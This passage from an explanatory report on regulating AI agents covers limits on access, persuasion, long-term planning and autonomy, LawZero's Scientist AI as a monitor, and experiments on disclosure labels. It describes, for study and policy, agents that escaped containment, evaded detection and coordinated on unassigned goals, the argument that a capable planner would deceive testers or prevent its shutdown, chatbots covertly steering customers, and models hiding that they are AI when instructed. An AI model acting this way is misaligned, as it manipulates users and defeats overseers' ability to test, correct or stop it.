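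Many limits are easy to test. Before a run starts, an engineer can try to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox and learn at once whether the connection is open. Such a check would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but not the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. *Securing AI testing environments* therefore advises testers to rehearse emergency shutdowns as well, so they can isolate a system quickly if a limit fails.

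### Why access limits do little against manipulation

The bookshop's assistant can steer customers without any of the access discussed so far. Even with no internet connection and no permission to charge cards, it can tell a customer that a sponsored novel is the best of the year. Participants in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues chose the books themselves, so banning the assistant from making purchases wouldn't have stopped the steering.

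Designs that control actions don't address this. Tallam says the proposed architecture governs what an agent may do and not what a model "is induced to say". CaMeL has no defence against a false summary that leads to no further action. The Rule of Two would let the bookshop's assistant read customers' private order histories and talk to customers, as long as it processed no untrusted text. The bookseller wrote the assistant's instructions, so they would normally count as trusted under this rule.

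Access limits protect people outside the conversation more than the people in it. The agent that pressured a software maintainer in AISI's test needed internet access to reach them, so blocking that access would have protected them. But a customer-facing assistant has to be able to reach the customer, so that kind of limit can't protect the customer.

A few limits on access still help slightly. Without memory of earlier visits, an assistant can't learn about a customer's weaknesses over several months. Withholding the list of sponsored books also helps, though the assistant could still push whatever sells best if its developer trained it to maximise sales. Preventing that would require a limit on the assistant's objective.

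## Limits on what an agent may pursue

Some researchers want to restrict the agent itself, not only what it can access. One proposal would stop conversational agents from adjusting their persuasion to a person's reactions, and another would ban highly capable agents that plan far ahead. AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI with no goals of its own. Others would limit how much an agent may do without human involvement.

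### Persuasion as a control loop

Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, compares a persuasive chatbot to a thermostat. A thermostat is part of a control system. The thermometer is the sensor, the temperature the owner has chosen is the target, and the controller turns the heating up or down. The controller repeatedly works out

error = target − measured value

and acts to make the error smaller. If the target is 20 degrees and the house is at 17, the heating comes on.

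In a conversation, the customer takes the place of the house. The target is whatever a third party wants the customer to do or believe, such as buying a sponsored novel. The sensor is anything that picks up the customer's reaction, such as the words they type or, with a microphone and camera, their tone of voice, facial expression and pupil size. The controller is the language model, which chooses the next message. If the customer says the novel sounds grim, it mentions the book's humour, and if the price seems to put them off, it mentions a discount.

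In one paper, Louis Rosenberg of the company Unanimous AI recommends that regulators ban platforms from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes, for example by banning the tracking of emotional reactions through voice, face or other bodily signals. In an article for CEPA, a policy think tank, he also proposes stopping AI systems from using what people say to persuade them.

The narrower ban is fairly easy to enforce, because an inspector can find out whether a product analyses faces or voices. But it wouldn't affect a bookshop assistant that works only with text. The broader ban would cover that assistant, but it is hard to apply because every useful chatbot adapts to what people type, for example by suggesting a different book when a customer says "I don't like horror". This adaptation differs from the forbidden loop only in its target, which an inspector can't identify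 without the assistant's instructions and training objective. The broader ban might also cover a stop-smoking coach that changes its approach when a user gets discouraged, unless the law exempts persuasion that people have asked for.

It is unclear how much harm either ban would prevent. In Google DeepMind's experiments, described earlier, conversations with a model that had only a hidden goal strengthened far more people's views on finance than information cards did, but fewer people's views on health. The cards couldn't adapt to the reader, but conversations differ from cards in other ways too, so adaptation may explain only part of the gap on finance.

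Rosenberg argues that AI systems differ from human salespeople, who also watch their customers and adjust, because AI systems can detect facial expressions and changes in complexion that people miss, and can store which arguments work on each person. Stored records also let a system adapt more slowly, from one conversation to the next. A bookseller could stop its assistant from adapting during a conversation but save a note that the customer responds to flattery, then use the note next time.

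Training can recreate the loop even if the agent keeps no notes. If a developer rewards a model for sales across a million conversations, the model can learn which phrases work on which kinds of customer and use them from its first message. An effective ban would have to cover stored profiles and training as well as live conversations.

### The argument against capable long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, are concerned with a different harm, an agent that escapes human control. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and would place strict controls on the resources needed to build them. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, explained the term on the Center for AI Policy podcast. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects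 to serve a given goal better over a long period. The argument for a ban has five premises:

1. A developer gives an agent a long-term goal, such as maximising its reward.
2. People can interfere with that goal, for example by withholding the reward or switching the agent off.
3. If the agent plans well enough and has the opportunity, it will therefore deceive people or take control away from them.
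4. Testing is unlikely to reveal whether a sufficiently capable agent would do this.
5. Nobody has another way to make sure that it wouldn't.

The third premise depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward a day, and each day there is a 0.1% chance that someone switches it off for good before it earns anything. If q is that chance and N is the number of days the agent cares about, then:

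expected reward = (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)^N

An agent that cares only about today gains about 0.1% by making a shutdown impossible. Over ten years, or 3,650 days, the expected reward is about 973 units if people can switch the agent off and 3,650 if they can't, so preventing a shutdown would nearly quadruple its expected reward.

Earlier work by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne sets out the argument's other assumptions. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and must gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must not rule out in advance that it would benefit from tampering with the source of its reward, and it must not lose much by experimenting with this. A takeover must also be possible. Cohen finds the assumption about tampering more plausible for reinforcement learning agents than for people, many of whom would refuse to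 enter a machine that gave them pleasant experiences.

The premise about testing rests on a dilemma that arises when a tester wants to know whether an agent would take an opportunity to escape human control. Offering a real opportunity is dangerous because the agent may succeed. If the opportunity is fake, a capable agent may notice and behave well in order to be released, so passing the test is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Cohen warns that tricking agents could work for years, with hundreds of papers confirming it, and then fail on the first agent that sees through the trick.

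Recent evidence partly supports both sides of the dilemma. Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, and several cybersecurity tests in 2026 ended with agents attacking real systems. But tests are still informative, because they have revealed cheating and recklessness in current models. The dilemma applies fully only to an agent that can recognise a fake opportunity and succeed with a real one.

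Testers could also offer an agent a small real opportunity, such as access to a file it has been told to leave alone, or examine its internal activations for signs that it believes the test is real. But good behaviour in small matters doesn't show what an agent would do if it could take over permanently. Cohen and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where a single failure would be irreversible.

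The third premise is less secure for current language models, which learn from human text before developers train them with rewards. In 2024, Cohen called them an "unholy hybrid" and rather weak reinforcement learners. Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people, because they would behave roughly as people do no matter how well they imitated them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues see more risk in imitation, because a model may pick up goals such as self-preservation from people's writing, and many copies of it working together could do more than the people it imitates.

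### Identifying a dangerous planner

Since a regulator can't safely test for the dangerous capability, it needs a proxy. Cohen suggests estimating what resources and training it would take to produce a dangerous agent, then banning long-term planners built with that much. The main measure is the number of calculations used in training. For a language model, a common estimate is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of word pieces in the training data

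Meta's Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which required about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations. A regulator can check this figure using the developer's records, and Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting.

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research criticises this measure in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025). Osogami notes that much of an agent's reasoning ability comes from calculations it makes while working, such as searching through many possible plans, and training records don't show these calculations. A limit on them would also be hard to apply, because an agent can save the results of one search and reuse them in the next.

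Cohen acknowledges that the measure is crude and that a ban would catch some harmless systems, but argues that it would be too dangerous for governments to wait for a more precise one. The ban could also rule out extremely useful agents, such as one that spends years coordinating research on a disease.

One of Cohen's designs would keep some of that usefulness by shortening the agent's horizon. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward earned during the current session. The session ends before the door opens, so the agent gains nothing by influencing the outside world. The person can still leave with what they have learned. But the agent couldn't deal directly with customers or markets, which makes it unattractive for many businesses.

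Long-term planning can also return through software built around a model. For example, a program might store notes on a ten-year goal and prompt a model every morning for the best next step. The model keeps no memory from one day to the next, but it has to plan years ahead to answer well. The combined system therefore plans for the long term, even if the model's developer never intended this.

### An AI that predicts and does not act

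Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI as an alternative to agents. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and argue that most of the dangers of losing control arise only when an AI system has all three. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain in *The Scientist AI* (2026) that the aim is to limit affordances and goal-directedness while developing intelligence. The system would do nothing except answer questions with probabilities.

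The design has two main parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight according to Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ prior × probability of the data if the theory is true

The prior favours simple theories. With a prior that halves for every extra bit needed to write a theory down, a theory that is ten bits longer starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Once the weights add up to 1, the system averages over all the theories:

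probability of an answer = sum of (weight of each theory × probability that the theory gives the answer)

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well and start with equal priors. Under one, a new drug has a 90% chance of being harmful, and under the other it has no chance. The system should answer 45%. A model trained in the usual way might use only the second theory and confidently report that the drug is safe. No computer can average over every possible theory, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only on specialised subjects with fairly short theories.

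Human writing is awkward training data for such a system because people often write to get something. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, describes a solution. Measurements, mathematical proofs and the results of running code enter the training data as facts, and everything else enters as a record of who wrote what and in what context. If a bookseller calls a novel the best of the year, the system is trained to treat this as a claim the bookseller made, which may or may not be true, rather than to imitate the sales talk.

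Another rule is that nothing in training may depend on the consequences of the system's answers. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then loses on purpose. The prediction is accurate only because the player made it come true. A system that learns from a fixed set of data is never rewarded for making its own predictions come true.

The system also checks its own answers for danger. Before releasing one, it estimates:

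added risk = P(harm if it answers) − P(harm if it stays silent)

In LawZero's example, someone asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55% chance that they would, then a 30% chance that revealing this estimate would lead to harm. Because 30% is above the limit its designers have set, the system withholds the answer.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has published theory but has not yet demonstrated a working Scientist AI. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announces a mathematical argument that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. According to the argument, the predictor would have to coordinate dishonest answers across many questions to cause serious harm. Training never encourages this and penalises the resulting inaccuracy.

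The proof depends on assumptions about how training behaves and on dangerous predictors being rare to begin with. LawZero has proposed experiments to test these assumptions. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

According to the November 2026 Be Giant article *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The system's first use will be to estimate whether another AI's actions could cause harm and block those that are too risky. A system restricted to making predictions, without goals, would then monitor another AI. It would have no motive to help the agent it watches, which is an advantage over using another agent as the monitor.

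The predictor would still miss some harm and raise some false alarms. Bengio and colleagues also say it must be at least as capable as the agent it guards. This requirement fits the theorems on weak filters discussed earlier, but would make the system expensive to run.

### Manipulation through answers

The philosopher Jessica Pepp and colleagues object that a system restricted to answering questions can still manipulate people through its answers. Bengio and colleagues accept that answers affect the world because people act on them. A system rewarded for long-term accuracy, for instance, would have a reason to make the world more predictable.

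Forecasts that make themselves true are a subtler problem. Suppose readers trust an AI system that publishes the probability p that a new novel will become a bestseller. If f(p) is the novel's actual chance after readers have seen the forecast, then the forecast is accurate when:

p = f(p)

This equation can have several solutions. A forecast of 10% might put readers off and leave the novel with a 10% chance, while a forecast of 80% might create enough excitement to give it an 80% chance. Both would be accurate, so a system whose only goal is accuracy could in effect choose the novel's chances.

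Bengio and colleagues reply that the system can predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. The system then can't choose between answers because only one is correct, but that answer may turn out wrong once people react to it. Bengio and colleagues also propose that the system withhold predictions that could influence the world unacceptably, such as by swaying an election.

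These replies work better against a model with a hidden agenda than against a user who openly asks for help influencing people. A bookseller, for example, could ask the system which of a hundred messages is most likely to make a particular customer buy a sponsored novel, then send that message. The customer might be manipulated even though every answer from the system was honest. Bengio and colleagues list large-scale manipulation among the possible misuses and would rely on the system's own check to block it. That check would need a definition of harmful manipulation, which is still disputed.

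Other critics think the proposal separates agents from non-agents too sharply. Bengio and colleagues describe a chess program as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and an ordinary classifier as not goal-directed. But a classifier that rates chess moves becomes a chess player if somebody plays its top-rated move every turn. The critics also doubt that the system would lack awareness of its own situation, because a good model of the world would probably include the system itself.

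Agency comes in degrees, and training makes a large difference. An agent trained for years to raise a company's share price has learned to give whatever outputs push the price up. A predictor trained for accuracy on fixed data should give the same answer regardless of what the user plans to do with it. This is a good reason to expect the predictor to be safer on its own, but systems built with it may still be unsafe.

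Bengio and colleagues explain how someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by writing a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and feeds back the result. They would use another copy of the system to block dangerous requests, but they say technical measures alone aren't enough and also call for legislation and treaties. LawZero plans to keep actions such as web searches in separate code that people can audit. An auditor could then see what the system can do, but a user who wanted an agent could write different code.

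A regulator would also have trouble confirming that a product really is a Scientist AI. An ordinary chatbot can give probabilities too, so the regulator would have to examine how the developer prepared the data and what the training rewarded. Scientist AI is a voluntary design, so it doesn't prohibit developers from building other kinds of AI. If governments allowed only such systems, they would ban most of the agents now in use. Bengio and colleagues don't propose this, and accept that specialised agents, such as those that drive cars, might operate safely.

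### Limiting autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They rank AI systems by autonomy, from the lowest level, where a model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next, to the highest, where a system can write and run its own code outside limits set by a developer. They oppose building systems at the highest level and prefer ones over which people keep some control.

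Osogami's proposal also limits autonomy, but the limit can rise as evidence accumulates. Each action available to an agent should be harmless by itself under normal conditions. The regulator then restricts how many actions the agent may take in a row:

The agent may take up to T actions without human involvement if there is good evidence that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions carries very low risk.

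Osogami proposes limiting the number of actions an agent may take. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing its task would have to consult someone. Osogami counts actions because an agent can always record what it has done, whereas nobody can observe the whole state of the world. Developers would send the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and the evidence from shorter sequences of actions. The limit could be lower for an agent that controls machinery than for one that writes reports.

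The simulated password theft described earlier shows how a limit on actions might help. At message 25, the agent committed to sending the fraudulent email. If each message counted as one action, a limit of 20 would have brought in a person before then. But that person might have told the agent to continue, as Anthropic's paid testers usually did when they saw a dangerous command.

Counting actions is easier than identifying a goal, but someone has to decide what one action is. Osogami suggests counting only actions with effects outside the agent, such as using an online service or controlling a machine. But a single action, such as running a program, can set off a thousand others. The limit therefore works only if the agent can't write its own programs, or if the count includes what those programs do. A simple count fails for systems at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because they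 can write and run their own programs.

The evidence is also hard to collect. An agent with 50 permitted actions can combine them in about 10¹⁷ different sequences of ten, so a developer can test only a tiny sample. Osogami also warns that an agent might behave well until a particular date, when it would already be in use. Osogami presents the rule as a starting point for further research and acknowledges that it would slow the growth of autonomy, as intended.

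Osogami proposes counting the joint actions of agents that work together, which a central controller could do or the agents could do by reporting to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by accident. This has since happened at AISI, where one agent left public messages online that later agents found and used.

A company could easily get around the limit by restarting the agent after every 20 actions and giving it notes from the previous run. Osogami also points out that training can teach a model to do in one step what previously took many, so agents would be able to do more and more within the same limit.

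*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead proposes defining standard levels of agency, and recommends that regulators require tests before release to check that an agent stays within its level even under attack. Even a highly capable system would have to operate at a low level in sensitive settings. This would avoid a single limit for every use, but testing the most capable agents would raise the dilemma that Cohen and colleagues describe.

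### Defining a forbidden design

All these proposals are hard to apply to products that combine several parts. A question-answering model becomes an agent when a program carries out its answers, and an agent limited to 20 actions can work all day if another program keeps restarting it. A regulator that inspects only the model would miss both cases. The definition has to cover the whole product, including its memory, instructions and surrounding software, and the regulator has to check again whenever any of these changes. The deployer, rather than the developer, may then be the one breaking the rule.

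Definitions based on purpose are also easy to dispute. Cohen and colleagues' definition depends on what an algorithm is designed to do, and a developer could describe the same product as a planner, an assistant or a predictor. Rules are easier to enforce when they refer to facts that a company can document. An inspector can check whether a product analyses faces, how many outside actions it may take before it needs a person's approval, and what its developer rewarded in training.

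Training rewards may be the most useful of these facts. A rule against rewarding customer-facing models for sales would leave the bookshop's assistant free to adapt to what customers say, while removing one reason for it to steer them. The bookseller could still write a sales goal into the assistant's instructions, so the rule would need to cover those too. For long-term planners, an inspector could check the length of time each reward covered. Even a short period wouldn't prove that an agent lacks longer-term goals, because training can produce goals that nobody intended.

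### Agents already on the market

In the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio cites METR research showing that AI systems have completed longer and longer tasks, measured by the time a person would need. Coding agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. The proposed restrictions on long-term planning and autonomy would therefore affect products that companies already sell.

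What Cohen and colleagues' ban would cover depends largely on how long "long-term" is. If a day is enough, the definition could include the leading coding agents, and the ban would apply to any that are capable enough to escape human control. If it means years, few current products would meet the definition. Governments would probably find it harder to ban a profitable product than one that doesn't exist yet.

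The incidents of 2026 make the argument for a ban less speculative. In September, Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* described agents that escaped containment, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. But these agents were mostly trying to succeed at assigned tasks. Their behaviour is stronger evidence that agents can get around human control than that they seek lasting power to protect their rewards.

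Osogami's limit would be awkward for agents that work this long. An agent that takes an outside action every ten seconds takes 2,880 of them in eight hours, so with a limit of 100, a person would have to step in 28 times. In Anthropic's experiment, people became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so frequent checks might add little safety. A much higher limit would be less disruptive, but the agent could do serious damage between checks.

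Scientist AI is unlikely to replace these agents soon, because customers want AI that does work for them and LawZero doesn't yet have a product. Nobody knows how much computing power it would need to match an ordinary model. Rosenberg's narrower ban would be the easiest of these measures to introduce, since a text-based shopping assistant doesn't need to read faces, but it would leave most of today's chatbots unchanged.

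## Whether transparency can replace design limits

Design limits are burdensome and often hard to define. Telling people what the agent is doing looks like an easier way to counter manipulation. The bookseller could keep its persuasive assistant, and customers who knew about the sponsorship could make up their own minds.

### Four things to disclose

For the bookshop's assistant, a disclosure could cover any of the following:

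- Identity: the customer is talking to an AI system.
- Sponsorship: a publisher has paid the bookseller to promote a particular novel.
- Persuasive intent: the assistant has instructions to get customers to choose sponsored novels. The disclosure might quote them.
- Tactics: a particular sentence, such as a false warning about low stock, puts pressure on the customer.

The bookseller can write notices about identity, sponsorship and intent in advance, but a warning about tactics depends on monitoring because it has to respond to the conversation as it happens.

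### The argument for substitution

The claim that disclosure can take the place of design limits rests on four premises:

1. Manipulation harms people because they don't know something about the system that is influencing them.
2. Disclosure gives them the missing information.
3. People who have this information resist the influence, or accept it by choice.
4. The people who receive the information are the ones who would otherwise come to harm.

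If all four premises hold, limiting the assistant's design adds little protection and removes options that some customers want. The premise about ignorance is nearly true by definition if manipulation must be hidden, as some philosophers think, but doubtful if it need not be, as others such as Klenk think. Experiments can test whether disclosure informs people and whether informed people resist.

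### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a short message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest were told nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

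Among participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% thought that an AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. Yet the label made no measurable difference to how far their views shifted. This is understandable, since an argument for paying student athletes is equally good or bad whoever wrote it. The researchers also chose little-known policies, on which people are easy to persuade, so that any effect of the label would be more likely to appear.

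In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested labels in conversation, where they might matter more because the AI can answer objections. Each of 1,500 UK adults discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra, which was instructed to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and to hide that goal. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it, in line with the approach of Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Attitudes shifted by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, and a statistical test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points.

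In this case the label supplied almost no new information. Between 98% and 99% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the group without a label falsely remembered seeing one.

Knowing that the other party is a machine can still protect people in ways these experiments didn't measure. For instance, someone might keep a medical problem to themselves or realise that an online romance is a scam.

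### Whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked

An on-screen label identifying an AI does not protect users if the deployer leaves it out, and it does not work for phone calls. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) compares labels with two alternatives. Provenance tools, such as hidden watermarks in AI-generated speech, help only people who know the tools exist and can interpret the results. The researchers prefer to build disclosure into the model, so that it states that it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. An AI companion could still answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which is a question about its role, but not to "Are you a human?"

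This proposal is itself a design limit, so even the simplest kind of transparency may need a restriction to make it reliable.

Current models don't meet this standard consistently. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, first surveyed 784 people in 49 countries on what they would write or say to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions. Others were personal questions, such as "Are you married?", or requests for a video call, and 37% weren't clearly attempts to find out.

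The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The instructions for these roles didn't mention disclosure. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%, and could differ widely between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and GPT-5.1 86%. The question's wording explained more of the variation than the choice of model did. Models also disclosed less often when they played a scammer or a fake dating match than when they played a service agent, although victims of deception most need an honest answer.

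A deployer can suppress most of this disclosure with a one-sentence instruction. When the researchers added "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the best-performing models, disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI close to 90% of the time when it had no role to play, and less than 5% of the time with this instruction. Newer models may be less affected by it.

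People who don't ask whether they are talking to an AI will often not be told. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), researchers asked models about their expertise but not whether they were AI. With neutral instructions, at least 99.8% of the answers disclosed that the model was an AI, compared with 36.2% when the models played professionals such as neurosurgeons and financial advisers.

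### Telling people what the system is trying to do

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, the method it would use and the order to conceal its goal. Attitudes in this group shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the others. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 issues. These participants argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they didn't leave early and wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label.

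The researchers presented the chatbot to participants as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so even people who didn't see the extra disclosure could have guessed that it wanted to persuade them. Learning the details seems to have mattered more than knowing that the chatbot had a motive. But the disclosure card revealed the chatbot's goal, its method and its orders to hide the goal all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The orders to hide the goal may have put people off more than the goal itself. If so, a campaign that gave no such orders could publish its instructions and lose less of its influence.

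Halving persuasion is also not the same as halving manipulation, because some participants may have discounted good arguments from a chatbot that was supposed to rely on facts and evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that the same disclosure would make chatbots less persuasive when governments use them to inform the public.

### Warning people about tactics

The largest effect of any disclosure comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 488 people in the US asked a chatbot for everyday advice. The chatbot, adapted from the one Shen and colleagues used, had a harmful hidden aim, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants also had DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation during the conversation. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned them that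 the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and those with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. The DISARM group didn't have to resist the chatbot to benefit. About 40% of their messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives.

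In DISARM, the chatbot planned each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one hidden aim. The interface displayed this plan instead of detecting tactics in the reply, which Smith and colleagues call an oracle design. They also tried to identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies. Two of the researchers agreed only moderately (kappa, a measure of agreement similar to alpha, was between 0.35 and 0.49), and a language model's agreement with them was close to chance (0.01 to 0.11). The experiment therefore measures how much nearly perfect information can help people. No company could offer the same protection against somebody else's chatbot today. The interface also revealed the hidden aim, so its effect can't be attributed to the tactic warnings alone.

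Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, used a real classifier. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten fixed points. In one case, it warmly recommended a hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than the alternative. The researchers compared five groups of 30:

- With no warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations.
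- A briefing on manipulative tactics before the tasks gave a rate of 60.0%, or 59.3% if participants also practised writing a manipulative message.
- In another group, an animated dog beside the chat barked when the classifier detected a tactic, and a message that participants could dismiss asked them to reconsider. They followed 53.7%.
- When participants had to write a reply to each of these messages before continuing, the rate was 63.0%.

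Only the dismissable warnings had a statistically significant effect. The effect was clearest in the choice of hotel, where half the people without warnings chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those with dismissable warnings. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from the briefings.

Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one, and the warnings didn't significantly change this. Noticing a tactic also didn't guarantee that people would resist it. They flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings or memories more than any other tactic, but still went along with 73% of the suggestions that came with those claims.

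In the group with dismissable warnings, roughly a third of the warnings were false. Each participant saw 28 replies from the chatbot, ten of which the script made manipulative. The classifier missed an average of 1.27 of those ten and raised 4.07 alarms on the other 18, a detection rate of about 87% and a false-alarm rate of about 23%. These figures are approximate because the chatbot didn't always follow the script. If only one reply in 100 were manipulative, the same rates would make about 96% of the warnings false. The researchers measured compliance only where they had scripted the steering, so they can't tell whether the false alarms also put people off good advice.

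### A label compared with a design limit

The bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the most useful test of whether transparency can replace design limits, because it allows a direct comparison between informing customers and changing the assistant. In the experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US each chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A randomly selected fifth of the books that participants saw were sponsored, so people who ignored sponsorship would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

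| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but didn't promote them | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly and avoid detection | 40.7% | 9.5% |

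The chatbot that listed sponsored books first, but did not otherwise promote them, was in effect working under a design limit. Its instructions were to ignore which books were sponsored, and customers read the original catalogue descriptions instead of its sales pitch. The sponsored books still had the best position on the screen.

One way to compare the two safeguards is to measure how much of the steering above chance each of them removed:

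share of steering removed = (rate without safeguard − rate with safeguard) ÷ (rate without safeguard − 20%)

The label and warning removed 5.7 of the 41.2 percentage points (14%), while taking away the persuasive instructions and the sales pitch removed 34.4 points (83%).

The label's effect is uncertain. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so they do not show that labels have no effect. But the smallest plausible effect of the design limit, 25.4 points, is well above the largest plausible effect of the label.

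The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers ran the label group in February 2026, about two weeks after finishing the groups it is compared with here, so the participants may have differed slightly. Nobody told the people in the listing-only group that sponsored books came first, so disclosure contributed nothing to that group's low figure. The experiment had no group with both safeguards. The limit was only an instruction, since the chatbot could still see which books were sponsored.

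The conversations suggest why the label did so little. The chatbots used nearly the same sales techniques with labels as without them. They gave caveats about unsponsored books far more often than about sponsored ones, and they often described the unsponsored books briefly and flatly. These two patterns were better predictors of a customer choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise was. Much of the steering therefore happened in the descriptions of unsponsored books, and a "Sponsored" label on one novel gives a customer no reason to distrust a lukewarm description of another. The chatbots occasionally even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

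The chatbot instructed to avoid detection had to keep its descriptions of all the books to a similar length, among other things. Sponsored choices fell by 20.5 points, more than three times the reduction from the label, and a statistical analysis linked over half of that fall to description length. Constraining how the chatbot wrote thus seems to have reduced sponsored choices more than informing customers did. It also made the remaining influence harder to notice, so a rule that bans only obvious pressure might leave customers with weaker steering that they almost never detect.

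Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. Anyone who answered no scored zero. A participant who saw the labels and regarded them as ordinary, open advertising might reasonably have answered no, so the 35.1% in the accuracy column doesn't mean that most people overlooked the labels.

Participants' later choices are better evidence that the labels left something out. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by 5.0 percentage points in the label group, almost the same as in the other two persuasion groups. If customers had already learned everything that mattered to them from the labels, the explanation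 should have changed fewer minds. However, most people who had kept their book kept it again, which suggests that the persuasion had led them to books they wanted.

### Why the results differ

Participants in both the bookshop and the policy experiment learned that a chatbot would promote something. This disclosure halved the chatbot's influence on policy views but had only a small and uncertain effect on which book people chose.

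One likely reason is that people learned different things. The bookshop warning said that the chatbot would promote some products, while the policy card quoted its instructions, including the order to conceal them. The familiar word "Sponsored" is also much less alarming than DISARM's notice that a chatbot could be manipulative.

People may also have had less reason to resist in the bookshop, because every title came from a list of readers' favourites, the researchers chose the sponsored ones at random, and participants paid nothing. A reader who fully understood the sponsorship could still sensibly take the book. Someone who learns that a campaign is trying to change their political views has more reason to resist.

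The studies also measured different outcomes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, like Smith and colleagues, asked people to rate their own beliefs soon after warning them that a chatbot was trying to change them. Some participants may have guessed that holding firm would reflect well on them. The experiments that measured choices found smaller effects. The label reduced sponsored choices by 9% in relative terms, and the dismissable warnings reduced compliance by 25%, compared with reductions of 50% and 78% in belief change. Even those choices had limited consequences, because participants did not have to stay in the hotels they chose.

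Existing data can't distinguish between these explanations. It would help to repeat the bookshop experiment with a card that quotes the chatbot's instructions, including the one to make sponsored books look much more attractive than the rest.

### Problems that better wording would not solve

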